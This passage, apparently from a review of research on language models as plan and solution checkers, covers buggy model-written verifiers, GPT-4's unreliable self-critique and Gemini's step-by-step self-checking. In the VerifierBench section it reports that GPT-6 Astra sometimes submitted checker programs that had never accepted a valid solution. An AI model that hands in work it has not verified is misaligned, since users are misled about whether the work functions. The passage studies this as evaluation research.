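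Other programs incorrectly implemented a rule stated in the prompt. In the crossword prompt, item *i* in the list of vertical answers holds the possible words for column *i*. Llama 3.1 70B's program applied the equivalent rule for rows correctly, but for columns it looked for the word at position *i* within the lists.

The hardest errors to notice are in programs that pass their tests. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones onto marked squares, the prompt defined a clear square as one without a wall, a stone or the player. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked only for walls, so the player could push one stone onto another. In runs without the domain-specific rule that no two objects may share a square, this code passed every unit test but scored zero on the evaluation problems. The rule would have exposed the error the first time two stones overlapped. Two models made a similar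 mistake in the 24 Game. To find the numbers left after a move, their code kept only those that differed from the two it had just used. This works for 1, 4, 6 and 8, but with 6, 6, 6 and 6 it discards all four numbers.

All these errors are systematic, because a program gives the same verdict on the same plan every time. In an LLM-Modulo loop, this can be worse than random error. If a bug makes the critic reject every plan with a duplicate number, more rounds won't get a correct plan of that kind accepted. If a bug makes it accept an impossible move, a model that tends to suggest that move will keep getting invalid plans accepted. Consistent errors are also easier to find, though, because one plan that triggers the bug is enough to reproduce it and trace it to a line of code.

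### Checkers written by the models of 2026

Newer models still write unreliable checkers when they have to work without known answers. In October 2026, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested 19 models on 222 tasks. Some tasks involve calling software functions correctly, some involve changing records in simulated services such as a bank or a shop, and others involve repairing a program. The model receives what it would need to solve the task, but writes a program that accepts or rejects anyone's solution. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid in total. The figures below are averages over tasks, and they include the cases in which a program crashed or gave no verdict:

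| Model | Valid solutions not accepted | Invalid solutions not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.3% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.5% | 3.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 78.9% | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in this comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 did even better when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming agents, where its two error rates fell to 24.2 and 9.6 per cent. All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The difference was largest on the tasks about changing records, which resemble planning most closely. On those tasks, the models' programs accepted only 28 per cent of valid solutions on average, compared with 79 per cent on the function-calling tasks.

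Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs did this, and they accounted for over 93 per cent of the false rejections. The remaining programs therefore accepted well over 90 per cent of the valid solutions they examined. They also failed to reject roughly 7 to 11 per cent of the invalid ones, so even these working programs were not sound as hard critics. The overall rates understate this problem because they include the programs that rejected everything, which rejected every invalid solution too. Those programs would be easy to catch by testing each on a single solution known to be valid.

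The models had no such solution. They could test their programs only on solutions they wrote themselves, and these often shared the program's mistake. For one repair to Django, a widely used web framework, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected valid changes to certain files, but the model's own test solution changed a different file and so didn't reveal the problem. On some other tasks, GPT-6 Astra submitted its program even though the program had never accepted a complete solution. In one, a shop task, the program had to count three office items using a list of keywords. The list left out headphones, so the program counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a banking task, its program allowed only certain operations and rejected every valid solution because the allowed operations left out a harmless request to view a customer's past disputes. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer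 hardly changed the overall score, but the model used up its 20 test runs far more often, sometimes before it had written the program.

These results differ from those of Cao and colleagues partly because the models received different information. Cao and colleagues' models wrote code for well-known puzzles and got feedback from tests with known answers. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a method that also relies on known answers. One prompt gives a model the wrong solutions its program accepted and the right ones it rejected, with instructions to diagnose the program's loopholes and excessive restrictions. A second prompt is then used to generate improved versions of the program.

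Known answers can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and discarded 45 because the benchmarks' own checking materials had faults. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the code that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

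## GPT-4 checking block plans, map colourings and number puzzles

A developer who has no checking program can ask a language model whether a plan is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues say that models cannot do this job, and cite two studies from their own group at Arizona State University that tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own Blocksworld plans. Stechly and colleagues, in a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, added Mystery Blocksworld, map colouring and the 24 Game.

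### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam and colleagues generated 100 Blocksworld problems and described them to GPT-4 in English. The planning prompt gave the rules, one solved example and the new problem. A separate prompt gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan it had just written, and asked whether the plan was valid and, if not, why it failed. This loop of planning and checking stopped when GPT-4 accepted a plan, or after 15 rounds. VAL then judged the final plan. For comparison, they ran the loop with VAL as the critic, and gave GPT-4 a single attempt with no critic.

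| Method | Problems solved out of 100 | Average number of plans per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 with itself as critic | 55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4 with VAL as critic | 88 | 4.18 |

The paper abstract's claim that self-critique "appears to diminish" performance is true only in comparison with VAL. Self-critique solved 15 more problems than a single attempt, although Valmeekam and colleagues point out that some of this gain may come from having more attempts.

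The bigger problem is that a user could not rely on GPT-4's approval. GPT-4 accepted 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those were wrong. The loop with VAL failed on 12 problems, but it would have reported them as failures.

Stechly and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 checks its own block-stacking plans and accepts a wrong one. An orange block starts on a yellow one, which is on a red one, and a blue block stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red and red on orange. GPT-4's first plan fails at step 9, which calls for picking up the red block from underneath two others. GPT-4 rejected this plan, but on the false ground that the blue block was on top of the yellow one at step 7. It rejected the second plan for a real fault. Every action in the third plan is possible, but the plan builds the wrong tower, with yellow on orange, orange on blue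 and blue on red. Only one of the three goal conditions, blue on red, is met. GPT-4 replied that this plan was valid, and the loop stopped.

### Four kinds of problem

The ICLR study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and ran the same kind of loop on 100 problems of each type. In the colouring problems, GPT-4 received a list of connected points and had to colour them so that no two connected points had the same colour. The networks can all be drawn without crossing lines, so each corresponds to a map, with points for countries and connections for borders.

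Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's judgment outside the loop. They gave it prepared solutions, some right and some wrong, and compared its verdicts with those of a sound verifier. The comparison covered 500 verdicts for each of three kinds of problem and 4,100 for the 24 Game.

| Problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as critic | False positive rate | False negative rate |
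|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.55% (64 of 345) | 15.48% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.09% (100 of 103) |
| Map colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| 24 Game | 5% | 3% | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |

The two lowest false positive rates are less impressive when read alongside the last column. GPT-4 accepted only 5 of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans, so it had few chances to accept a wrong one. Its accuracy there was 79.6 per cent, while rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4 per cent. On map colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4 per cent, less than the 76.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting everything.

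Mystery Blocksworld is also the best evidence in these studies that GPT-4 relied on familiar text. It differs from Blocksworld only in its wording, where picking up a block becomes "attack" and a clear block becomes a "province". A critic that looked up each precondition would do equally well on both, but GPT-4 accepted about 85 per cent of the correct plans in Blocksworld and 3 per cent in Mystery Blocksworld.

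With so many false negatives, a loop of generation and criticism discards correct answers. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier report on the colouring experiment, traces each run. In 40 of the 100 runs GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point, but as critic it recognised none of them. In 39 of these runs it claimed conflicts that did not exist and went on to a worse answer. In the other run the correct colouring came in the last round, so it became the final answer. GPT-4 accepted a colouring in only four runs, and all four were wrong.

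### Invented edges and preconditions

Many of the explanations GPT-4 gave with its verdicts were false. For one network of 14 points, GPT-4 proposed a colouring with three conflicts, between points 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13. When checking this colouring, it found the first conflict, missed the other two, and reported a false one between points 0 and 3, which are not connected. Its most common mistake was to notice two points of the same colour and wrongly claim that they were connected. In the separate test of 500 colourings, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* counts 256 in which GPT-4 invented a connection and 107 in which it misstated a colour. GPT-4 invented a connection in 72 of the 100 colourings that the researchers had constructed to be correct.

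In Blocksworld, GPT-4 usually rejected wrong plans but rarely identified what was wrong with them. If a plan included an impossible action, GPT-4 had to name the first such action and the precondition that failed. If a plan could be carried out but missed the goal, GPT-4 had to name the goal conditions that were not met. Stechly and colleagues list the results by type of plan. Added together, these show that GPT-4 rejected 296 wrong plans and gave a correct explanation for 24 of them, or 8 per cent.

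In the 24 Game, too, the accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts differed from the accuracy of its calculations. GPT-4 had to work out the value of each expression before judging it. When one operation in a correct expression had been changed, it got the new value right only 47.5 per cent of the time but still rejected 92.1 per cent of these expressions. It calculated 24 for 81.6 per cent of the correct expressions but accepted only 79.1 per cent, so it must have rejected some that it had calculated correctly. In another case, it corrected an attempt with the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 by offering (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53, as the right answer.

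False criticism can make the planner's next attempt worse. In one Mystery Blocksworld problem, the only legal first move is "feast object b from object c", which in ordinary Blocksworld means taking block b off block c. GPT-4's first plan opened with this move and went wrong at step 3. As critic, GPT-4 objected to the opening move instead, claiming that the starting facts did not include "province object b", although the prompt listed it. GPT-4's next plan replaced the legal opening with an impossible move, and it still had not solved the problem after all 15 rounds.

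GPT-4 also accepted corrections without checking them. In the colouring study, the researchers deliberately told it that a correctly coloured pair was in conflict. GPT-4 "fixed" the alleged conflict in 94 per cent of 1,083 cases, the same rate at which it fixed the first real conflict in a colouring.

### Two very different false positive rates

In both studies, researchers tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld plans, but they selected the plans in different ways and found very different false positive rates. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans, a rate of 84 per cent. Stechly and colleagues found a rate of 18.55 per cent.

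The 84 per cent figure covers only the last plan of each run, and a run normally ends because GPT-4 has accepted a plan. If GPT-4 correctly rejects four wrong plans and then accepts a fifth wrong one, the figure includes the mistake but not the four correct rejections. A wrong plan could count as rejected only if it was the last one when a run reached its fifteenth round, and there were seven of these. The figure is therefore the share of wrong final plans that GPT-4 had approved, not the rate at which it accepts wrong plans overall.

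The paper's averages give a rough estimate of that second number. At 3.48 plans per problem, GPT-4 judged about 348 plans and rejected 248 of them before the run ended. If all 248 were wrong, it accepted 38 of 293 wrong plans, or 13 per cent. It probably also rejected a few correct plans, which would raise the figure slightly.

For the 18.55 per cent, the researchers assembled 500 plans of five kinds, 100 of each:

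| Plans shown to GPT-4 | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 78 |
| Containing an impossible action | 100 | 30 |
| Possible, but missing the goal | 100 | 2 |
| Random | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4's own, correct | 55 | 53 |
| GPT-4's own, wrong | 45 | 17 |

This sample has the opposite bias. GPT-4 rejected all but two of the 200 plans that were random or missed the goal, and these easy cases lower the average false positive rate. It accepted 17 of the 45 wrong plans it had written itself, a false positive rate of 38 per cent, and these are the kind of plans it would have to check in a loop.

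The wrong plans accepted in this table add up to 49, not the printed 64, which would make the overall rate 14 per cent. The Blocksworld accuracy of 71.8 per cent doesn't match the printed error counts either, since 64 false positives and 24 false negatives would leave 82.4 per cent of the verdicts correct. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so the rate of 18.55 per cent is less exact than its two decimal places suggest.

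Of GPT-4's own plans in the sample, 55 were correct and 45 wrong, the same split as the final plans in the 2023 loop, but the paper says only that they came from GPT-4's output. If they were the same plans, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the wrong ones in the loop and 17 in the later test. Part of the gap would then come from the prompt, because the later test made GPT-4 list the unmet conditions in a fixed format.

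### How far to trust an accepted plan

A user of such a system wants to know how likely a plan is to be correct once the critic has accepted it. This probability is the critic's precision for valid plans, and it depends on three numbers: *p*, the chance that a plan is correct before anyone judges it; *t*, the rate at which the critic accepts correct plans; and *f*, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

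Take 1,000 first attempts at Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 gets 40 per cent right, so 400 plans are right and 600 are wrong. With a false negative rate of 15.5 per cent, it accepts 84.5 per cent of the right plans, which is 338. With a false positive rate of 18.6 per cent, it accepts about 112 of the wrong ones. It has then accepted 450 plans, of which 338, or about 75 per cent, are right. In general:

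share of accepted plans that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the chance that a plan is right and the critic accepts it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that a plan is wrong and the critic accepts it.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The critic's approval multiplies the odds that a plan is right by *t*/*f*. For Blocksworld this factor is about 4.5, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 3 to 1. For map colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2 per cent of the right answers and 6.5 per cent of the wrong ones, so the factor is below 1. The counts are so small that this difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the colourings GPT-4 approved were more likely to be right.

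The effect of a low *p* is clearest in the 24 Game, where GPT-4 solved only 5 per cent of the problems in one attempt. At its measured error rates, about 29 per cent of the answers it accepted would be right, even though it judged 87 per cent of answers correctly.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the formula to repeated attempts. Write *s* for the bottom of the fraction, which is the chance that the critic accepts any one attempt. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of being right, the chance that the system ends with a correct, accepted answer after at most *N* attempts is

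(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The second factor is the chance that the critic accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the product can't exceed the first factor. More attempts raise the chance that the user gets an answer without making an accepted answer more trustworthy.

For GPT-4 in Blocksworld, *s* is about 0.45. The formula therefore predicts that the critic will accept a plan within 15 rounds on all but about one problem in 8,000, and that the loop will solve about 75 problems in 100. The actual loop did much worse. It ran out of rounds on 8 problems in 100, and 54 of the 92 plans it accepted (59 per cent) were right.

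### Hard problems get more chances to go wrong

Those eight runs are a clue to what the simple calculation leaves out: some problems are much harder than others. An extreme, invented case makes the effect easy to see. Suppose that GPT-4 always writes a right plan for 40 of the problems and never does for the other 60. The average is still 40 per cent, and the critic's error rates stay as they were. The running totals are then:

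| After round | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8 | 11.2 | 75% |
| 2 | 39.0 | 20.2 | 66% |
| 3 | 39.9 | 27.6 | 59% |
| 5 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 51% |
| 15 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 41% |

In the first round, 75 per cent of the accepted plans are right, as the formula predicts. The critic soon accepts right plans for nearly all the easy problems, which then leave the loop. The later rounds consist almost entirely of hard problems, where every plan is wrong and each new attempt gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong plan. The last 14 rounds add six right plans and 46 wrong ones, which lowers the share of right plans to 41 per cent. The real loop's 59 per cent lies between the figure for this extreme case and the 75 per cent for equally hard problems.

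*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the same effect in programming. Models wrote 200 programs for each of a set of small tasks. A limited set of tests acted as the critic, and a much larger set determined which programs were correct. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, so the false positive rate rose with the number of attempts. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even when computing time was left out of the calculation.

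An average success rate can mislead when problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model solved a mathematics problem 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96 per cent of them. The real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

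Retrying is probably not the only reason for the low share of correct plans in GPT-4's loop. The calculation used *f* = 0.186, an average that includes many random plans. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, *t* was 53/55 and *f* was 17/45. With those values, the formula gives 63 per cent, already close to the observed 59. But if those plans came from the ends of loops, they would be a biased sample too. The published data can't show how much of the shortfall comes from repeated attempts and how much from GPT-4's tendency to accept its own mistakes.

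Taking a majority vote over several of the critic's verdicts may not help, since the critic tends to accept a convincing wrong answer each time. In the mathematics data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. Nine verdicts did work better than one on a set of difficult science questions, so a builder would have to test majority voting on each kind of problem.

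### Guessing again, with a sound verifier

With a sound verifier in the loop, GPT-4 did better on all four kinds of problem. To test whether the improvement came from the feedback, Stechly and colleagues varied how much feedback the verifier gave. It reported only that the answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. Finally, they removed the feedback altogether and resent the original prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

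| Problems | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Map colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| 24 Game | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |

Fresh attempts kept most of the gain. Fifteen of them in map colouring, and 25 in the 24 Game, did slightly better than any kind of feedback. They also take less computation, because the prompt does not grow with each failure. But the verifier was essential. When the researchers replaced it by taking the most common of 15 answers, the scores were 42, 4, 14 and 6 per cent in the order of the table, hardly different from a single attempt.

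The same test casts doubt on a well-known success for self-evaluation. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a model rates its own partial solutions during a search, had solved 74 per cent of the same 24 Game problems. For about the same money, Stechly and colleagues generated 150 plain attempts per problem, used a sound verifier to pick out a correct one, and solved 70 per cent.

They conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, which fits three of the four rows but not Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 87 problems when the feedback named the first error and 60 when it said only "wrong", a gap too large to be chance. The 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues points the same way on a smaller sample, with 43 of 50 problems solved when the feedback named the first error and 37 of 50 when it said only "wrong". Listing every error brought no further gain in either study.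 Gundawar and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini on calendar problems. Fresh attempts recovered only 28 of the 47 points that first-error feedback had gained in Blocksworld, so a builder who can get a precise error message from a sound verifier has good reason to use it.

In map colouring, the self-criticism loop scored so badly because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings when it had them. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 runs while receiving its own largely false criticism, about as many as it solved with accurate feedback, so the false criticism didn't reduce its chance of finding an answer.

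### Checking step by step

Most of these verdicts came from prompts that left GPT-4 little or no room to reason before it answered. In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues repeat the tests with prompts that told it to think step by step first:

| Problems | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved in the loop, before → after | Loop with a sound verifier (first error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
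| Blocksworld | 18.55% → 7.6% | 15.48% → 23.9% | 55% → 53% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% → 3.2% | 97.09% → 72.8% | 0% → 5% | 8% |
| Map colouring | 6.5% → 10.7% | 95.8% → 60.2% | 2% → 0% | 37% |
| 24 Game | 10.4% → 0.2% | 20.7% → 4.3% | 3% → 32% | 38% |

In the 24 Game, GPT-4 was a good critic when it wrote out the arithmetic. It was right in 98.8 per cent of its verdicts, and by the formula about 96 per cent of the answers it accepted would be right, up from 29 per cent. It also produced 17 times as much output text. The loop solved 32 of 100 problems, compared with 38 with the sound verifier, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models cannot verify, because the same model checked the same puzzles badly when it did not write out the arithmetic.

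The Blocksworld result is harder to explain, because the false positive rate fell by more than half but the loop did no better. Repeated attempts could be the reason. At a false positive rate of 7.6 per cent per round, a problem that GPT-4 cannot solve still has a 69 per cent chance of ending with an accepted wrong plan within 15 rounds. The paper doesn't report how these runs ended, so readers can't check this explanation.

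Checking a map colouring takes around two dozen comparisons, and step-by-step prompting was not enough to make GPT-4 reliable at it. Tests of one model from June 2023 cannot show whether this was a limit of that model or of language models in general. In Blocksworld, at least, the limit was not general. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent when it checked its own plans action by action.

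## Gemini checking its own plans action by action

When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step before judging a Blocksworld plan, its loop did no better. In December 2025, Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, which gives the critic much more specific instructions. The critic checks a plan one action at a time, as VAL does, but a language model does all the lookups. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the scores come from October 2024 model versions, which are now two years old.

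### The loop and the critique prompt

The loop is much like the one around GPT-4, with Gemini as both planner and critic. When the critic rejects a plan, the next planning prompt includes all the failed plans and their critiques, with a request to explain and fix the error. After ten revisions, the loop returns the latest plan, whether or not the critic approved it. VAL grades that plan, but Gemini never receives the grade.

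The rules, problems and plans are all in PDDL. The planning prompt includes 16 solved problems. The critique prompt opens with the domain definition and gives a procedure to repeat for every action:

1. Look up the action's preconditions in the definition.
2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the new state.

The prompt requires Gemini to check every action and give one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. Writing out the state makes the next check easier, because Gemini can look up a fact in the latest state instead of working it out again from the whole plan.

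Bohnet and colleagues also tried adding example critiques and voting. To get eight examples, they wrote one critique by hand, had the model produce more on training problems, and kept those whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. With voting, Gemini critiques the same plan five times and the loop follows the majority verdict.

### From a wrong plan to an accepted one

The paper shows one Blocksworld run at length. At the start, block b5 is on b2, b2 is on b1, and b1 is on b4, which is on the table next to b3. The goal is to have b3 on b2, b2 on b5, and b1 on b4, where it already is.

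The first plan puts b3 on b2 and b5 on b3, then tries to pick up b2 from underneath them. The critic passed the first eight actions and correctly rejected the ninth because b2 was not clear. It also wrongly judged that b2 was not on the table, although the fourth action had put it there. The second plan fails because it tries to lift b3 while b5 is on top of it. The third reaches the goal in six actions but then tries to pick up b1 from the table, although b1 is on b4. The critic caught both errors. It finally accepted an eight-action plan, which is valid but wastes two moves after reaching the goal by lifting b1 off b4 and putting it back.

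Even in the last critique, the state written after the sixth action lists b3 as both clear and not clear, because Gemini carried the old "not clear" forward. No later action involved b3, so the contradiction did no harm.

The printed examples also have mismatches that the paper doesn't explain. In the Blocksworld run, the final critique checks an eight-action plan, but the plan printed just before it is the faulty first plan. In the Mystery Blocksworld excerpt, the second plan begins with "feast b1 b4", but the critic rejected it for beginning with "overcome b1 b4". These could be copying errors in the appendix. If they aren't, the critic was checking plans it had not received, and it approved a faulty plan in the Blocksworld run.

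### How close the loop came to a perfect checker

For comparison, Bohnet and colleagues ran the same loop with VAL as the critic. The last column of the table is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from VAL.

| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| The same, with voting | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
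| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| The same, with voting | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | all |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

The first Blocksworld set has 600 problems. Gemini solved about 299 of them in one attempt, 513 with self-critique and 536 with voting. VAL would have added only 13 more. Much of the gain came from the first revision.

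In Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct plan, Gemini's loop with voting solved as many problems as the loop with VAL. But renaming the actions still made it much harder for Gemini to write a correct plan.

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and the hard set has up to eight packages and four cities. Even with VAL, Gemini reached only 38.8 per cent on that set, so most of the failures were in planning. In Mini-Grid, a robot has to find its way through rooms and use keys. On the hard Mini-Grid set, self-critique raised the score by less than four points, which could be chance, while VAL raised it by almost thirteen. Mini-Grid descriptions are long, and some runs ended early because the prompt reached its length limit.

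These scores don't show how often an approved plan is right. If the critic approves a wrong plan for a problem that Gemini would never have solved, the score is the same as if it had rejected every attempt. This hardly matters on the main Blocksworld set, where 64 of the 600 final plans were wrong with voting. Even if the critic had approved all 64, about 89 per cent of its approved plans would have been right, compared with 59 per cent in GPT-4's loop. In Mystery Blocksworld, 62 per cent of the final plans were wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many of those the critic had approved, so the share of approved plans that were right could be anywhere from 38 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

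Self-critique also helped other models on the main Blocksworld set, raising GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0 to 89.5. Gemma 2, a smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, gained a little on Logistics and nothing on Blocksworld, so the procedure seems to need a sufficiently capable model. With only one solved example in the planning prompt, scores also rose in all nine other planning domains the researchers report. The gains ranged from 3 points, in a domain that was already almost solved, to 96 points. Each domain had only 21 problems, and the researchers left out a tenth domain where no method had done well.

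### Taking the instructions away

Bohnet and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them one after another and running each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. In every version, the first plan was right for 55 to 57 per cent of the problems.

| Critique prompt | Solved after ten revisions | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight example critiques, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
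| Eight example critiques, two votes | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Eight example critiques, no voting | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No example critiques | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also no domain definition | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also no three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The last version still asks for written-out reasoning ("chain-of-thought"), but it gained only 1.4 points over the first attempt. As with GPT-4, a general instruction to reason was not enough, and the prompt apparently also has to specify what the model should write down.

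Each row of the table keeps the deletions from the rows above it, so the 64.0 per cent is the score of a critic that had neither the procedure nor the rules. The table doesn't show how well the critic would have done with the rules but without the procedure. Removing the rules alone lowered the score by only about five points, probably because Blocksworld is so common in training data that Gemini could supply the rules itself. It would not be able to do this for a company's private scheduling rules.

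The weakest critic failed mainly by approving wrong plans, which can be inferred from the number of calls. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so 1,000 problems need at least 2,000 calls. The version with this critic made 3,400, which leaves 1,400 for all later rounds. A run that used every round would need about 20 of these, so at most about 70 runs can have reached the limit. Since 425 of the final plans were wrong, the critic must have approved at least 350 of them.

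With the full prompt, false positives were again the most common error, and false negatives were very rare. This helps explain why two votes did as well as five. A tie counts as a rejection, so with two votes both critiques must approve the plan. This stricter rule does little harm when the critic seldom rejects correct plans. Voting had slightly worsened results in the mathematics data that Iyengar analysed, where the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Gemini's mistakes on block plans must have varied more from one critique to the next.

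The ablations don't include a loop in which Gemini's critic gives only its verdict and Gemini then tries again from the original prompt. That comparison would be useful because fresh attempts with a sound verifier recovered more than half of GPT-4's gain in Blocksworld, so the explanations in Gemini's critiques may matter less than the verdicts.

### The earlier prompts on the newer model

Gemini gained far more from self-critique than GPT-4 had in the studies by Valmeekam and colleagues and Stechly and colleagues. The obvious explanation for the difference is that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a better model, but Bohnet and colleagues have evidence against that. They ran Gemini on the 600 problems with one solved example and the critique templates from the GPT-4 study:

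| Language | Reasoning written out | One attempt | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Yes | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | No | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With English prompts and no written reasoning, Gemini did worse than GPT-4 had done and gained almost nothing from criticizing itself. Switching to PDDL doubled its first-attempt score, and adding written reasoning let self-critique raise the score by 26 points. In the main experiment, which used 16 solved examples and the action-by-action prompt, Gemini started at 49.8 per cent and gained 36 points. The earlier negative results therefore depended partly on the prompts. They were accurate for the loops the researchers ran, but too narrow to support the general claim that language models can't criticize their own plans.

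Bohnet and colleagues describe their method as working without an external verifier. The loop uses none while it runs, but a validator helped choose the eight example critiques. That help made little difference, since the critic scored 79.5 per cent without the examples and 79.7 per cent with them.

A more serious limit is that the critique prompt contains the complete rules in PDDL. Anyone who has those rules can give them to VAL instead and get a sound verdict. Bohnet and colleagues justify self-critique by saying that perfect checkers are unavailable for most planning tasks of interest, such as holiday trips, but the full rules for those tasks are usually unavailable too. The English half of the table comes closest to testing that situation, but its best result was 29.7 per cent, and even those problems had exact rules. The study is strong evidence that a model can follow a checking procedure,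 but much weaker evidence that it can replace a checker where nobody has been able to write one.

### Critics without the procedure

An experiment from October 2026 seems at first to contradict the Gemini result. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in English and checked every action against hidden PDDL rules. The five domains include Blocksworld, Logistics and two new ones, about assigning hospital beds and sharing traffic between servers. Ten of the tasks have no solution. The researchers chose models without built-in long reasoning, so the models are old for a 2026 study.

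In 1,200 of the 1,800 runs, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the other 600 it worked as an agent, carrying out one action at a time with tools for inspecting the state. One impossible action ended the run. Switching off a server that was still handling traffic, for example, counted as a failure at once. These are the success rates on the solvable tasks for the methods that matter here:

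| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, asked directly | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Whole plan, reasoning first | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Whole plan, Self-Refine | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Whole plan, Tree of Thoughts | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| Agent | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Agent with critic | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

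Self-Refine, a loop of drafting and self-critique, gained nothing overall. But the researchers allowed its critic to report only unknown names, wrong arguments and faulty formatting, because earlier work had found self-critique of a plan's meaning unreliable. They told it to ignore impossible actions, which Gemini's critic looked for. Under every prompting method, 46 to 64 per cent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, and these plans made up 89 per cent of the failures.

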